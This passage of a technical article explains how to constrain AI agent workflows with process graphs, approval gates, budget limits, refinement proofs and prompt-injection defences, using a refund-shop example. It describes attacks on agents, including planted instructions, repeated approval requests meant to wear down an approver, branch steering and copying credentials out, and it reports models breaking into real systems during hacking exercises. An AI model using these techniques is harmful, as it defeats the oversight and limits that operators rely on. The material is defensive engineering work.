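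Two other papers help explain these results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the task's importance, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation also erodes the skills people need to supervise it. If so, an approver who has seen thousands of correct refunds may become worse at spotting a wrong one.

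### Remedies

One remedy is to show approvers more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but an earlier step copied the raw invoice data into the file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

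| What the approver sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them in the last step may also have reduced harmful approvals. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the two fuller versions. Half of all requests were harmful, and nobody made more than 12 decisions after the practice round, so the study can't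 show whether the better screens still help after 50 requests.

Another idea is to have users set rules in advance so that they are asked less often. Yan gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an assistant that attempted 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on each action separately, while another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

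The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but weakened protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. These rates aren't directly comparable, because participants who chose "never" saw fewer of the requests. But the group with rules also blocked less overall, by about 20 percentage points. Some participants may simply have welcomed the extra help, since nearly everyone in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The experiment shows that fewer requests don't automatically lead to more careful answers, but it doesn't explain why the rules made people more willing to approve.

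Process graphs can limit repeated requests for approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether an agent could wear down its approver by asking repeatedly. None of the seven systems where they could measure this limited such requests within a run. In simulations, repeated requests still succeeded against their own design 45% to 60% of the time. In the refund procedure, no edge leads back to approve, so the agent can ask only once per run. A customer could still start many runs, and an approver who handles 200 refunds a day may tire just as a programmer does.

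The last remedy is to have software review the commands. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

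The proof about the refund graph would be the same with a classifier in the approve step, because it already allows for an approver that answers "yes" to anything. The shop could also require a "yes" from a classifier and then from a member of staff, who may know things that no software has on record, such as that a whole delivery of kettles arrived broken. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

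## Bounding the number of actions in a run

An approval gate can stop a run from paying too early, but it doesn't limit how many steps or model calls the run makes before anyone sees a request. Before the first run, an engineer can often calculate from the process graph the most steps, calls or money that one run could use.

### Longest paths and loop counters

If a graph has no cycles, no run can visit a step twice, so no run is longer than the longest path. Let *L*(*v*) be the largest number of steps a run can take from step *v* onwards, counting *v* itself. At the exit, *L* = 1. For every other step,

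*L*(*v*) = 1 + max *L*(*u*),

where *u* ranges over the steps that *v* has an edge to. Software works backwards from the exit and looks at each edge once. To bound model calls instead, it adds 1 only at steps that call a model.

The refund procedure has no cycle if we leave out the ask step for the moment.

| Step | Most steps from here to the end | Most model calls from here to the end |
|---|---|---|
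| reply | 1 | 1 |
| pay | 2 | 1 |
| approve | 3 | 1 |
| propose | 4 | 2 |
| route | 5 | 3 |
| extract | 6 | 4 |
| authenticate | 7 | 4 |

Each question then sends the run around the loop once, through ask, extract and route, which adds three steps, two of them model calls. The guard allows three questions, so a run takes at most 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 steps and makes at most 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 model calls. If the engine may retry each call twice, the bound on model calls rises to 3 × 10 = 30.

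When loops are nested, their bounds multiply. If the shop lets the approver send a case back to the extract step at most twice, and the question count resets each time, a run can make three passes of up to 13 steps each. Adding the authenticate, pay and reply steps brings the bounds to 42 steps and 28 model calls, or 84 calls with retries. If the question count carries over instead, the bounds fall to 24 steps and 16 calls, or 48 calls with retries.

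Retries can also nest unintentionally. If the library that sends requests to the model also retries twice, each call in the original procedure can take 3 × 3 = 9 attempts, so ten calls can take 90.

The graphs that Bhardwaj and colleagues study, in which a late failure can restart finished steps, have a similar bound. If step *v* may make *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole graph may restart *R* times, a run makes at most

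(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

attempts. Three steps with three attempts each and two restarts give 27. The proof follows two numbers, the restarts left and the attempts left. A restart refills the attempts but always uses up one of the restarts, so the process has to end.

### Where to enforce each limit

A limit on the number of steps doesn't limit how long one step can take or how much it can cost, so the shop needs several limits, enforced in different places. The time and money figures below are examples.

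| What the limit covers | Refund procedure | Where software must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| steps | 16 per run | in the engine, before it takes the next edge |
| retries | 2 per model call | in one layer of the software only |
| time | 30 seconds per attempt | in a timer that can interrupt the step |
| money | $1 per run | before each call, using the call's highest possible cost |
| consequential actions | 1 payment per run | at the payment service |

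**Steps and retries.** Many frameworks already offer a counter. Hou and colleagues note that the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its `max_turns` setting. Problems often come from where the software stores the count. Chen and colleagues found a project that counted a sub-agent's failures but reset the count every time it wrapped the sub-agent again, so the count never reached its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues read the number of restarts from a permanent log. When they removed that safeguard to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test never ended. They also found six cases in their own work of a declared limit that no code enforced.

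**Time.** A program that checks the clock only between steps can't interrupt a step that hangs. If every attempt has its own time limit, the total time is at most the sum of those limits, which Wei (2026) writes in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* as Σ *τ*ᵥ(*b*ᵥ + 1), where *τ*ᵥ is the limit for one attempt at step *v* and *b*ᵥ is the number of retries. With a limit of 30 seconds each, the refund procedure's 30 model calls take at most 15 minutes. This doesn't include waiting for people, which Bhardwaj and colleagues explicitly leave out of their termination theorem. The shop could add an edge from ask to reply that the procedure follows if a customer hasn't answered after a week.

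If code limits each call to 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the prices are $3 and $15 per million respectively, a call costs at most 2.7 cents and thirty calls cost at most 81 cents. Khan (2026) points out in *Token Budgets* that providers also charge for some models' hidden reasoning, which the output limit may not cover, so the actual cost could exceed this estimate.

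Software that checks usage only after a call can detect an overrun but not prevent it. In one trial in *Agent Contracts* (2026), the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that this monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before the monitor detects it. The remedy is to reserve the most a call could use before it runs, then return what it doesn't use. However, Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times what is actually used, so a strict limit will refuse some calls that the budget could have covered.

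Parallel agents can overspend even when each one checks the budget first. If five agents read the same balance at once, all five may find enough money for one more call. In Khan's experiment, agents that shared an unprotected counter exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. When a lock let only one agent at a time check and reserve, none of 30 runs exceeded it. The budget can also be divided in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives to its sub-agents never exceed its own budget. Software checks this for the whole tree of agents before the first model call. By induction, total spending stays within the top-level budget, provided that retries draw on the same budget.

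A spending cap on the whole account is a poor substitute for a limit on each run. In a post on Google's developer forum, *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user describes a research agent that looped for almost four days and processed over 26 million input tokens. According to the user, the account's cap took effect four days late, when the expected delay was ten minutes.

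**Consequential actions.** The allowance of two retries must not apply to `pay`, because a retry after a lost response could pay the customer twice. The payment service can prevent this by refusing a second request with the same refund number, since it records whether the first payment went through and what payments other runs made. The engine has neither record, so it can't prevent a double payment by counting payments itself.

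### Rules with a deadline in steps

Some policies limit the distance between two events instead of the length of the whole run. One example is "after the approver says yes, the customer gets a reply within two steps". Logicians call this a bounded-response rule and write it as

□(yes → ◇≤₂ reply),

where □ means "always" and ◇≤₂ means "at some point in the next two steps". Without the deadline, this would be a liveness property. With the deadline it is a safety property, because two steps without a reply are enough to show a violation. Software can therefore check it by searching the graph together with an automaton, as it did for "no payment before approval".

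This automaton has to count.

| Current state | The approver answers "yes" | The reply step runs | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 2 steps left | idle | idle |
| 2 steps left | 1 step left | idle | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | violated | idle | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A second "yes" doesn't restart the countdown, because the earlier deadline still applies. The refund procedure satisfies the rule because pay and then reply follow a "yes", but the procedure would fail if the deadline were one step.

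For a deadline of *k* steps, the automaton needs *k* + 2 states, one for each number of steps left plus "idle" and "violated". It can't have fewer, because runs with different numbers of steps left must be in different states. For example, three more steps without a reply break the rule if three steps were left, but not if five were.

The rule "a reply comes within 15 steps of authentication" therefore needs 17 states. It holds for the refund procedure, whose longest run has 16 steps, but a search that ignores guards would repeat the ask loop too many times and report a false violation. To prevent this, the engineer has to split each of the eight steps by the number of questions asked so far, from zero to three, which gives up to 8 × 4 × 17 = 544 combinations of step, question count and rule state. That is small, but a deadline of 1,000 steps needs 1,002 states, and checking two such rules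 together can need about a million. The number of states grows faster for rules about an exact distance. To check that a reply comes *exactly* *k* steps after every request, when requests and replies can coincide, an automaton must track which of the last *k* steps contained a request, and there are 2ᵏ possibilities.

A runtime monitor can avoid most of this growth for ordinary deadlines by storing the number of steps left as an integer, but its results apply only to the run it monitors.

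### The $47,000 loop

Chen and colleagues use the research pipeline with the $47,000 bill as their example of a loop without an exit, but the incident is less well documented than its fame suggests. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, names the engineer Teja Kusireddy as the source. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which summarizes the original account, a team at GetOnStack used four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and they repeated this for 11 days before anybody noticed.

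The weekly costs in the account ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, not $47,000. Okodi attributes the rest to infrastructure and computing costs not itemised in the original. But Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, describes the whole $47,000 as spending on model calls.

The version with a faulty graph is also a reconstruction. Chen and colleagues cite Anhaia's post, which describes agents sending each other messages but no graph with a missing edge. Anhaia adds that the original account has only the phrase "four LangChain agents", and that their roles, including analysis and verification, come from a later news article. It is therefore unclear whether there was a graph for a tool to check.

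GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that GetOnStack's account is also a product pitch. Okodi is building a monitoring product, and Anhaia's post advertises a guide to AI agents. None of the three retellings adds an invoice, a log or a second witness. Something like this probably happened, but the only evidence for the sum is GetOnStack's own account.

Runaway spending is well documented. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from 21 agent frameworks and related projects, each with a quoted report or statement, but because of how he selected them, they can't show how common the problem is. Fortune (2026) quotes a chief executive named Jenkins, whose agent spent $1,000 in a weekend.

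If the story is accurate, a limit on exchanges across the whole conversation would have stopped the loop. Okodi suggests a threshold of ten exchanges on the same task. In Chen and colleagues' version, if verification could return to analysis at most three times before moving on to the summary, a run would have at most ten steps (one research, four analysis, four verification and one summary). A separate limit on each agent's turns might not have helped, because each message may have started a new run of the agent that received it and reset its count to zero.

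Anhaia also recommends a budget for each conversation, and a $50 limit would have worked. Another recommendation is a detector that computes a short code from each request and stops the run when the same code appears twice. Language models often rephrase requests, and changing one word changes the code, so the detector can miss repeats that the counter would still count.

### What happens at the limit

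Stopping a run halfway can do harm. Suppose the shop sets the engine's overall limit to 15 steps, one fewer than the longest refund run needs. A run with three questions and an approval would stop right after the payment, and the customer would hear nothing. A time limit can do more harm if it interrupts the pay step after the request has been sent but before the receipt arrives, because nobody then knows whether the customer has the money.

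The table of longest paths helps avoid the silent payment. Before a step that is hard to undo, the guard can require that enough steps remain to finish properly. For pay, that is *L*(pay) = 2 steps. The guard should also require enough money for three attempts at writing the reply. If all three fail, code can send a fixed message.

A run that can't finish can hand the case to a person. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget for this. If the ceiling is *W* and the reserve is *r*, the work must stop at *W* − *r*, which leaves *r* for writing a handover without raising the total. For a refund, the handover should include the order number, the customer's answers, the limit the run reached and, above all, whether a payment has gone out.

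Rolling back is an option if the run has only changed the shop's own records, since a database can usually restore them. A rollback can't unsend an email, and taking back a refund would be another payment, which needs its own approval and can also fail.

Different limits call for different responses. Agentproof, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, lets a violation trigger a warning, block the action, halt the run or escalate to someone else. A warning might be enough when a run reaches its twelfth step, but the service should always block a second payment. Wei proposes a fixed order for repairs, in which the system retries the failed step, then changes part of the plan, and makes a new plan only if both have failed. Nobody has yet tested Wei's design.

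The software should also record why the run stopped, because another attempt may correct a bad answer but won't repair a broken checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish runs that have used up their attempts, runs that are waiting for approval, and runs whose checking program can't determine whether the work is correct. Before they made this distinction strict, 24 of their checkers reported faulty work as work they couldn't assess, which ended runs that might have succeeded on another attempt.

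Limiting the number of actions does not limit the size of each one. If a run can make at most *n* payments of at most £*a* each, it can pay out at most £*na*, but if payments have no maximum size, a single approved payment could empty the shop's account. Similarly, a limit of one deletion per run might not have saved the data of the company that lost its database and backups within seconds, because one deletion can be enough to destroy both.

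## Making the running system obey the verified graph

The approval proof and the step limits apply to the refund graph, and to the shop's program only if it behaves like the graph. Suppose the function behind the reply step, which should only write a message, also loads the shop's payment library because a developer once used it to look up receipts. That function can send money without approval. Every check on the graph still passes, because the graph shows the order of the steps and not what the code inside each step can access.

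A proof about the graph applies to the running system only if two conditions hold. First, every effect on the outside world must go through the interface that the proof covers. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, and security engineers call it complete mediation. Second, the running program must match the verified model. For example, it must make a payment only when the model would, and for the same amount.

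A proof checker can help with the match, but mediation usually remains an assumption. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), Lean checks the formal argument but not whether the monitor's hooks in the operating system catch every relevant action.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the intended isolation had been in place.

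### Refinement

An engineer can prove that a program matches a model by comparing a small abstract machine, which shows what should happen, with a concrete machine, which describes what the program does. In each step, a machine in state *s* receives an action *a* from the AI, produces an event *e* and moves to state *s*′. The event is an effect on the outside world, or "no effect" if the machine rejects the action. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) defines which steps are acceptable.

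For the refund payment, the abstract machine needs only three kinds of state.

| | Abstract machine | Shop's program |
|---|---|---|
| State | no approval | the refund's database row has no approved amount |
| State | approved for £30 | the row has an approved amount of 3,000 pence and no payment mark |
| State | paid | the row has a payment mark |
| Event | pay £30 | a request to the payment service for 3,000 pence |
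| Event | no effect | no request |

The policy is that the machine may pay £*x* only in the state "approved for £*x*", and must then move to "paid". The AI's actions are the values it puts into the slots, such as the label in route. The approver's answer doesn't come from the AI, so the machine allows for both a "yes" and a "no".

The program refines the abstract machine if three conditions hold, in the definition that Moon and Varshney use:

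- **Start:** the two machines begin in matching states.
- **Step:** whenever the machines are in matching states and the program takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state.
- **Policy:** if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the program's step satisfies the program's version of it.

Most mistakes in the code violate the step condition. Suppose the payment service expects pounds and the program sends the number 3,000. The event is then a request for £3,000. The abstract machine has no matching payment, so the proof fails, whereas a check on the order of steps would have missed the mistake.

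A less obvious mistake is to mark the row only after the payment service has responded. If the response is lost, the money has gone but the row is unmarked. The abstract machine is in "paid", which doesn't match the row, so the proof fails again. This is the same double payment described in earlier sections, but here the error is in the code rather than the graph.

The fix is to mark the row before sending the request. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that does this for tool calls by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it if the outcome is unknown. In the refund proof, a marked row has to match two abstract states, "paid" and "about to pay", because the program can't determine which is true after a crash. The program must not resend the request, so nobody gets paid twice, but a customer may go unpaid until somebody checks with the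 payment service.

### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney's theorem combines refinement with the black-box treatment of the model. If the abstract machine satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of typed actions, and the program refines the abstract machine, then every step of every run of the program satisfies the program's policy, regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof takes five steps.

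1. Take any run of the program, with actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. They may come from a language model, a random generator or an attacker.
2. By the start condition, the abstract machine begins in a matching state.
3. By the step condition, the abstract machine can match the program's first step, then its second, and so on. By induction, this gives an abstract run with exactly the same actions.
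4. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so the abstract run satisfies its policy at every step.
5. By the policy condition, each step of the program does too.

In the refund example, the first premise is that the abstract machine pays £*x* only after a "yes" to £*x*. The proof is the earlier one-line proof with the amount added. If someone has also proved the refinement, the theorem extends this property to the real payment requests.

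Refinement requires every step of the program to have a match in the abstract machine, but the program doesn't have to do everything the abstract machine can do. A program that refuses every refund would therefore pass. The theorem protects the shop's money but doesn't guarantee that any customer gets a refund.

The theorem also covers only the events in the concrete machine. A corollary extends it to the deployed system, provided each effect the system can have on the outside world corresponds to one of those events. The call hidden in the reply function would break this condition without affecting the proof. Moon and Varshney list three ways a verified system can still fail, of which the proof checker Dafny detects only the first: the refinement proof fails, an effect bypasses the interface, or the policy leaves out something people wanted.

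### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents as graphs. Its main loop runs a node, reads the label that the node returns and follows the edge with that label. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action, proving that the agent reads files only inside a configured workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stays within a maximum number of steps. The loop does not carry out any other request.

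Language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) wrote the specification, the model of the loop and the proofs. This creates a risk that a specification is empty, either because any program would satisfy it or because it only restates the code. To reduce this risk, the language model that wrote the safety rules saw only the interface and a template of properties, not the code. Each result then had to pass three checks.

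| Check | What the software does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | parses the specification and checks its types | success within 30 seconds |
| Vacuity | removes most of the invariant and empties the supporting proofs | Dafny rejects the altered version |
| Discrimination | has a model plant a plausible error in the proof file | Dafny rejects the altered version |

The researchers ran the process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. For comparison, they also let the rule-writing model see the code. Every path through the workflows passed all three checks, and Dafny verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then compiled the verified source into Python. When the researchers fed the Python code a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted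 events.

One specification still contained a rule that restricted nothing. In the document workflow, the agent should read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model with access to the code identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty throughout. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and nothing restricted the documents. The model without access to the code recorded documents in the tool-call field, so the rule did apply to them.

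The three checks missed this because they test a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen in a run. For the refund procedure, an engineer would use the software to look for a run in which the shop pays. If there is none, the proof of "no payment without approval" is worthless, because the rule holds only because the shop never pays.

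The file rule has a possible weakness too. As published, it requires a path to start with the name of the workspace folder. The path `/workspace/../payroll.csv` meets this condition, but the two dots lead back out of the folder, so the rule protects other files only if some other code resolves the path first. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) prove that the file tools in *L3M*, an agent runtime from Amazon written in Lean, can't name a path that climbs out of the permitted folders. Like the file rule, their theorem covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can have a harmless name, so the runtime checks links separately when it opens a file.

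PocketFlow is also a small case. Moon and Varshney point out that a wider interface needs more proof, and that their theorem is about a state machine, not the running Python. A team that installs the ordinary PocketFlow package isn't running the code that Dafny compiled.

### What the shop still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold for the real system. For PocketFlow, it includes the policy, the matching between the two machines, effect exclusivity, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into typed actions. If that code parses the output incorrectly, it still produces a value of the same type, which the proof also covers. The code would be dangerous only if it did something else with the text, such as running it as a program.

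L3M's trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and a few programs such as git, but not the language model. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks but argue only informally that the checks work together, so they have no safety theorem for a whole session.

A shop that builds its refund procedure with an ordinary graph framework has to trust more than this, starting with the extraction of the graph from the code. Xavier and colleagues call an extraction correct if the graph contains every step of the program and no others, and has an edge exactly where the program permits a transition. A missing edge can hide a violation of a safety property. An extra edge, like an ignored guard, can cause a false alarm about safety or hide a run that can't finish.

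LangGraph makes missing edges easy to create. A node can return a `Command` that names the next node, so no edge has to appear in the graph's definition:

```python
def propose(state) -> Command[Literal["approve"]]:
    amount = ask_model(state)
    if amount < 20:
        return Command(goto="pay", update={"amount": amount})
    return Command(goto="approve", update={"amount": amount})
```

According to LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command*, the annotation in the first line lists where the node can go, and LangGraph needs it to draw the graph. Here the developer added the shortcut for small refunds but forgot to update the annotation, so the drawing has no edge from propose to pay, and a check on the drawing would miss the path around the approver. LangChain advertised Command as a way to build "edgeless graphs", in which a node can pass control to any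 other node.

An engineer can depend less on extraction by having the engine check that each transition is on the verified list of edges before taking it. If a transition isn't on the list, the run stops, which is annoying but doesn't cost the shop any money.

The framework and the language it runs in are also part of the trusted base. In Python, code in one part of a process can generally change data in another, so a library that the reply step loads could set the approver's stored answer to "yes". In *Agenra*, by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), a compiled Lean program checks every tool call, but Python still translates the policy and carries out the calls. They state that their interface doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. The shop can keep code in other steps from changing this data directly by running the guard and the pay step in a separate process, which the other steps can reach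 only by sending it a request.

Refinement proofs can reduce how much of the runtime must be trusted. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) first proved safety for abstract state machines that coordinate several agents. Those proofs didn't cover the deployed Rust program. Four more proofs, in the verification tool Verus, connect the program to the state machines, but they rely on two axioms that must still be trusted.

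A model is most likely to get around a correct graph by using credentials it can access, such as the payment password. L3M gives each tool tokens that limit what the tool can reach, but Eisenach and colleagues treat cloud credentials as a separate problem, because the cloud provider decides what a credential allows. They add that an agent able to read a key can copy the key into a file it is allowed to publish.

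The shop should therefore give the payment password only to the process that runs the pay step. A tester can then try to make a payment from every other step's environment. The shop can also compare the payment service's list of refunds with the engine's log each day. A refund without a matching run shows that money can be paid out by another route. Neither test can prove that no such route exists.

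### Steps that can run any code

Suppose a developer gives the extract step a tool that runs Python code, so the model can calculate dates. The tool's input type is "text", so it accepts any Python program, including one that contacts the payment service. The rule "call only tools on the approved list" still holds in every run, because the Python tool is on the list. The proof is still valid, but it excludes very little. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell or code-evaluation action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

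A stricter policy would require predicting what a program will do from its text, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. The simplest alternative is to refuse tools whose effects the runtime can't model, such as shell commands, as Sankar and colleagues do. They also assume that every consequential call passes through their runtime. In simulated attacks, it stopped 24,461 calls, 13% of which used such tools.

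The shop could instead run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without a network connection or passwords. This is a reasonable choice for calculating dates, but the guarantee then depends on the sandbox and the operating system. L3M has a sandboxed shell without network access, and by default a second model reviews each command. It also has an unsandboxed shell, which requires a special permission and which Eisenach and colleagues exclude from their argument for confinement. Operating systems also have flaws. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, which let programs gain extra rights on Linux and went undiscovered for nearly ten years.

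L3M also lets an agent write new tools in a restricted form of Lean. The program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the system rejects a program that uses anything else. A tool for calculating dates would need no access. This keeps much of the flexibility of general code while still limiting what each tool can access. However, Eisenach and colleagues haven't proved that a malicious program can't affect the computer while Lean is loading it.

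### Graphs that change after verification

A proof covers one version of a graph, and developers will release others. Suppose the shop decides that staff should approve a claim before the model fills in the amount.

| Version | Order of steps for an eligible claim |
|---|---|
| Old | authenticate, extract, route, propose, approve, pay, reply |
| New | authenticate, extract, route, approve, propose, pay, reply |

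Both versions pass the coverage check, because every path to pay goes through approve. Suppose the model provider has an outage while a run is in the propose step of the old version, and the shop installs the new version before the run resumes. LangChain explains that LangGraph's saved record of a run doesn't include the edges, and that a resumed run starts again at the beginning of the node where it stopped. The run therefore repeats propose and follows the new edge to pay without ever having visited approve.

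LangChain describes rerouting edges between existing nodes as safe for runs in progress. Such a run can indeed continue, but if it switches from one verified graph to another partway through, it can still make an unapproved payment. To prevent this, the shop can let each run finish on the version it started with, or add a guard to the pay node that checks for a stored "yes".

Someone may also change a graph on purpose. Xavier and colleagues consider an attacker who can edit workflow files and adds a branch that bypasses the approver, though they know of no such attack. They propose requiring verification before every release, which works only if the attacker can't change the release system or the checking tool. Some frameworks can also add agents or change transitions during a run, and the software then has to repeat the checks or forbid the change.

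The engine can enforce this by storing a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) of the verified version and refusing to run any version whose hash differs. L3M uses hashes for its build scripts, so a person approves the exact bytes they have read, and any edit cancels the approval. For the refund procedure, the hash would have to cover the code inside each node as well as the edges, because a developer could otherwise add a payment to the reply function without changing the graph.

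Even a change that only widens permissions can block a legitimate task. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao give the example of a task that may delete file B once and file A once. The system checks these permissions in that order and uses the first one that fits. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the original permissions did not allow.

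Their software compares the old and new permissions and certifies a change if every sequence of calls that used to work still does. In a test with 51 changes they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that didn't. The certificate doesn't cover safety, because a change can preserve every existing task and still allow something new, such as a second email where the limit used to be one. The shop could likewise raise its limit from one payment per run to two without disrupting any refunds, so it has to check the new version against its payment policy separately.

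## Limiting the harm of a wrong answer inside a permitted step

A refund program that matches its verified graph exactly can still pay £600 for a returned £30 kettle if the extract step selects the customer's television order, as in the earlier example. Every transition is permitted, and every contract holds because the television order belongs to this customer and £600 does not exceed the order's price.

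Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their graph system at BMO can follow the permitted transitions and still misinterpret a case. On simulated retail tasks, their graphs raised the single-run success rate for all four models they tested, but only to between 73% and 81%.

A wrong answer can be an ordinary mistake or the result of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that a model will read. Several defences limit the damage from both, but each still allows a different kind of error.

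| Defence | What code can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| narrow type or range | the value is one of the permitted ones | it is the wrong one |
| lookup in a trusted record | the value matches the record | it is the wrong record |
| quoted evidence | the quotation appears in the source | it doesn't support the answer |
| data tracking | no untrusted data reaches a protected argument | trusted data is wrong, or the tracking has gaps |
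| minimum level of caution | the answer is at least as cautious as the policy requires | the answer is too cautious |
| cap on payments | total losses stay below a known sum | losses occur below that sum |

### Narrow slots

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into two models. One reads untrusted text but can't act. The other chooses actions, and the first may pass it only whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. None of these types can hold a command. The design also keeps lists of these values short, because a long list of numbers could encode text.

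In the shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues, the reading model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. An instruction planted in a review therefore can't reach the acting model, and attacks of this kind never succeeded in any of the three agents they built. But their threat model excludes misleading content, and a hundred fake reviews full of praise would still raise the median support score.

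Narrow outputs can also confine the damage to one item. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that looks for invoices by making a separate model call for each file. Each call returns only yes or no, so a malicious file can cause the assistant to count it as an invoice but can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

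The refund procedure has three free-text slots: the reason in extract, the justification in propose and the message in reply. A sentence such as "the manager has already agreed to this" could pass from the customer's message into the reason, and then into the justification that the approver reads. Restricting the reason to "unwanted", "faulty", "wrong item" or "other" prevents this, provided the propose step doesn't see the original message.

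For the reply, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the customer's words from the model's input once they are no longer needed. The model would then write its message from the outcome, the item and the amount. It could still promise money after a refusal, so a shop that wants a guarantee against this has to use fixed templates to state the outcome.

### Trusted records and quoted evidence

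If a shop gives only full refunds, having code look up the price, as suggested earlier, prevents the model from inventing an amount. In the television example, however, the model chose the wrong order, so the lookup would still return £600. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend restricting a customer-service agent to the logged-in customer's data. This stops it from retrieving somebody else's order, but it would not help here because both orders belong to the same person. The shop could have the customer pick the item from a list of past purchases, or it could compare the order with the barcode on the returned parcel.

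When a model has to judge something, such as whether a kettle is broken, it can cite its evidence. Luo and colleagues require each step to return supporting evidence with its findings. In the refund procedure, the route step could quote the sentence that reports the fault, and code could check that the sentence appears in the customer's message. This check would catch invented quotations, but not a customer who lies or a model that quotes "It isn't broken, I just don't like the colour" as proof of a fault.

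### Planted text can't add actions, but it can change values

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant commits to two calls, one that reads today's entries and one that emails them to the boss's address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, because the assistant has already committed to both calls when it reads them. They can still change the body of the email, which the plan leaves open to be filled in from the calendar.

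A frozen process graph gives the same protection, since its author fixed the steps before any customer wrote a message. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity, meaning that the plan determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security is a separate property that protects those calls' arguments and the values that decide the conditions.

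Without data flow security, an attacker can choose which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In the refund procedure, a persuasive message might lead the model to answer "eligible", and the run would take a permitted edge for the wrong reason.

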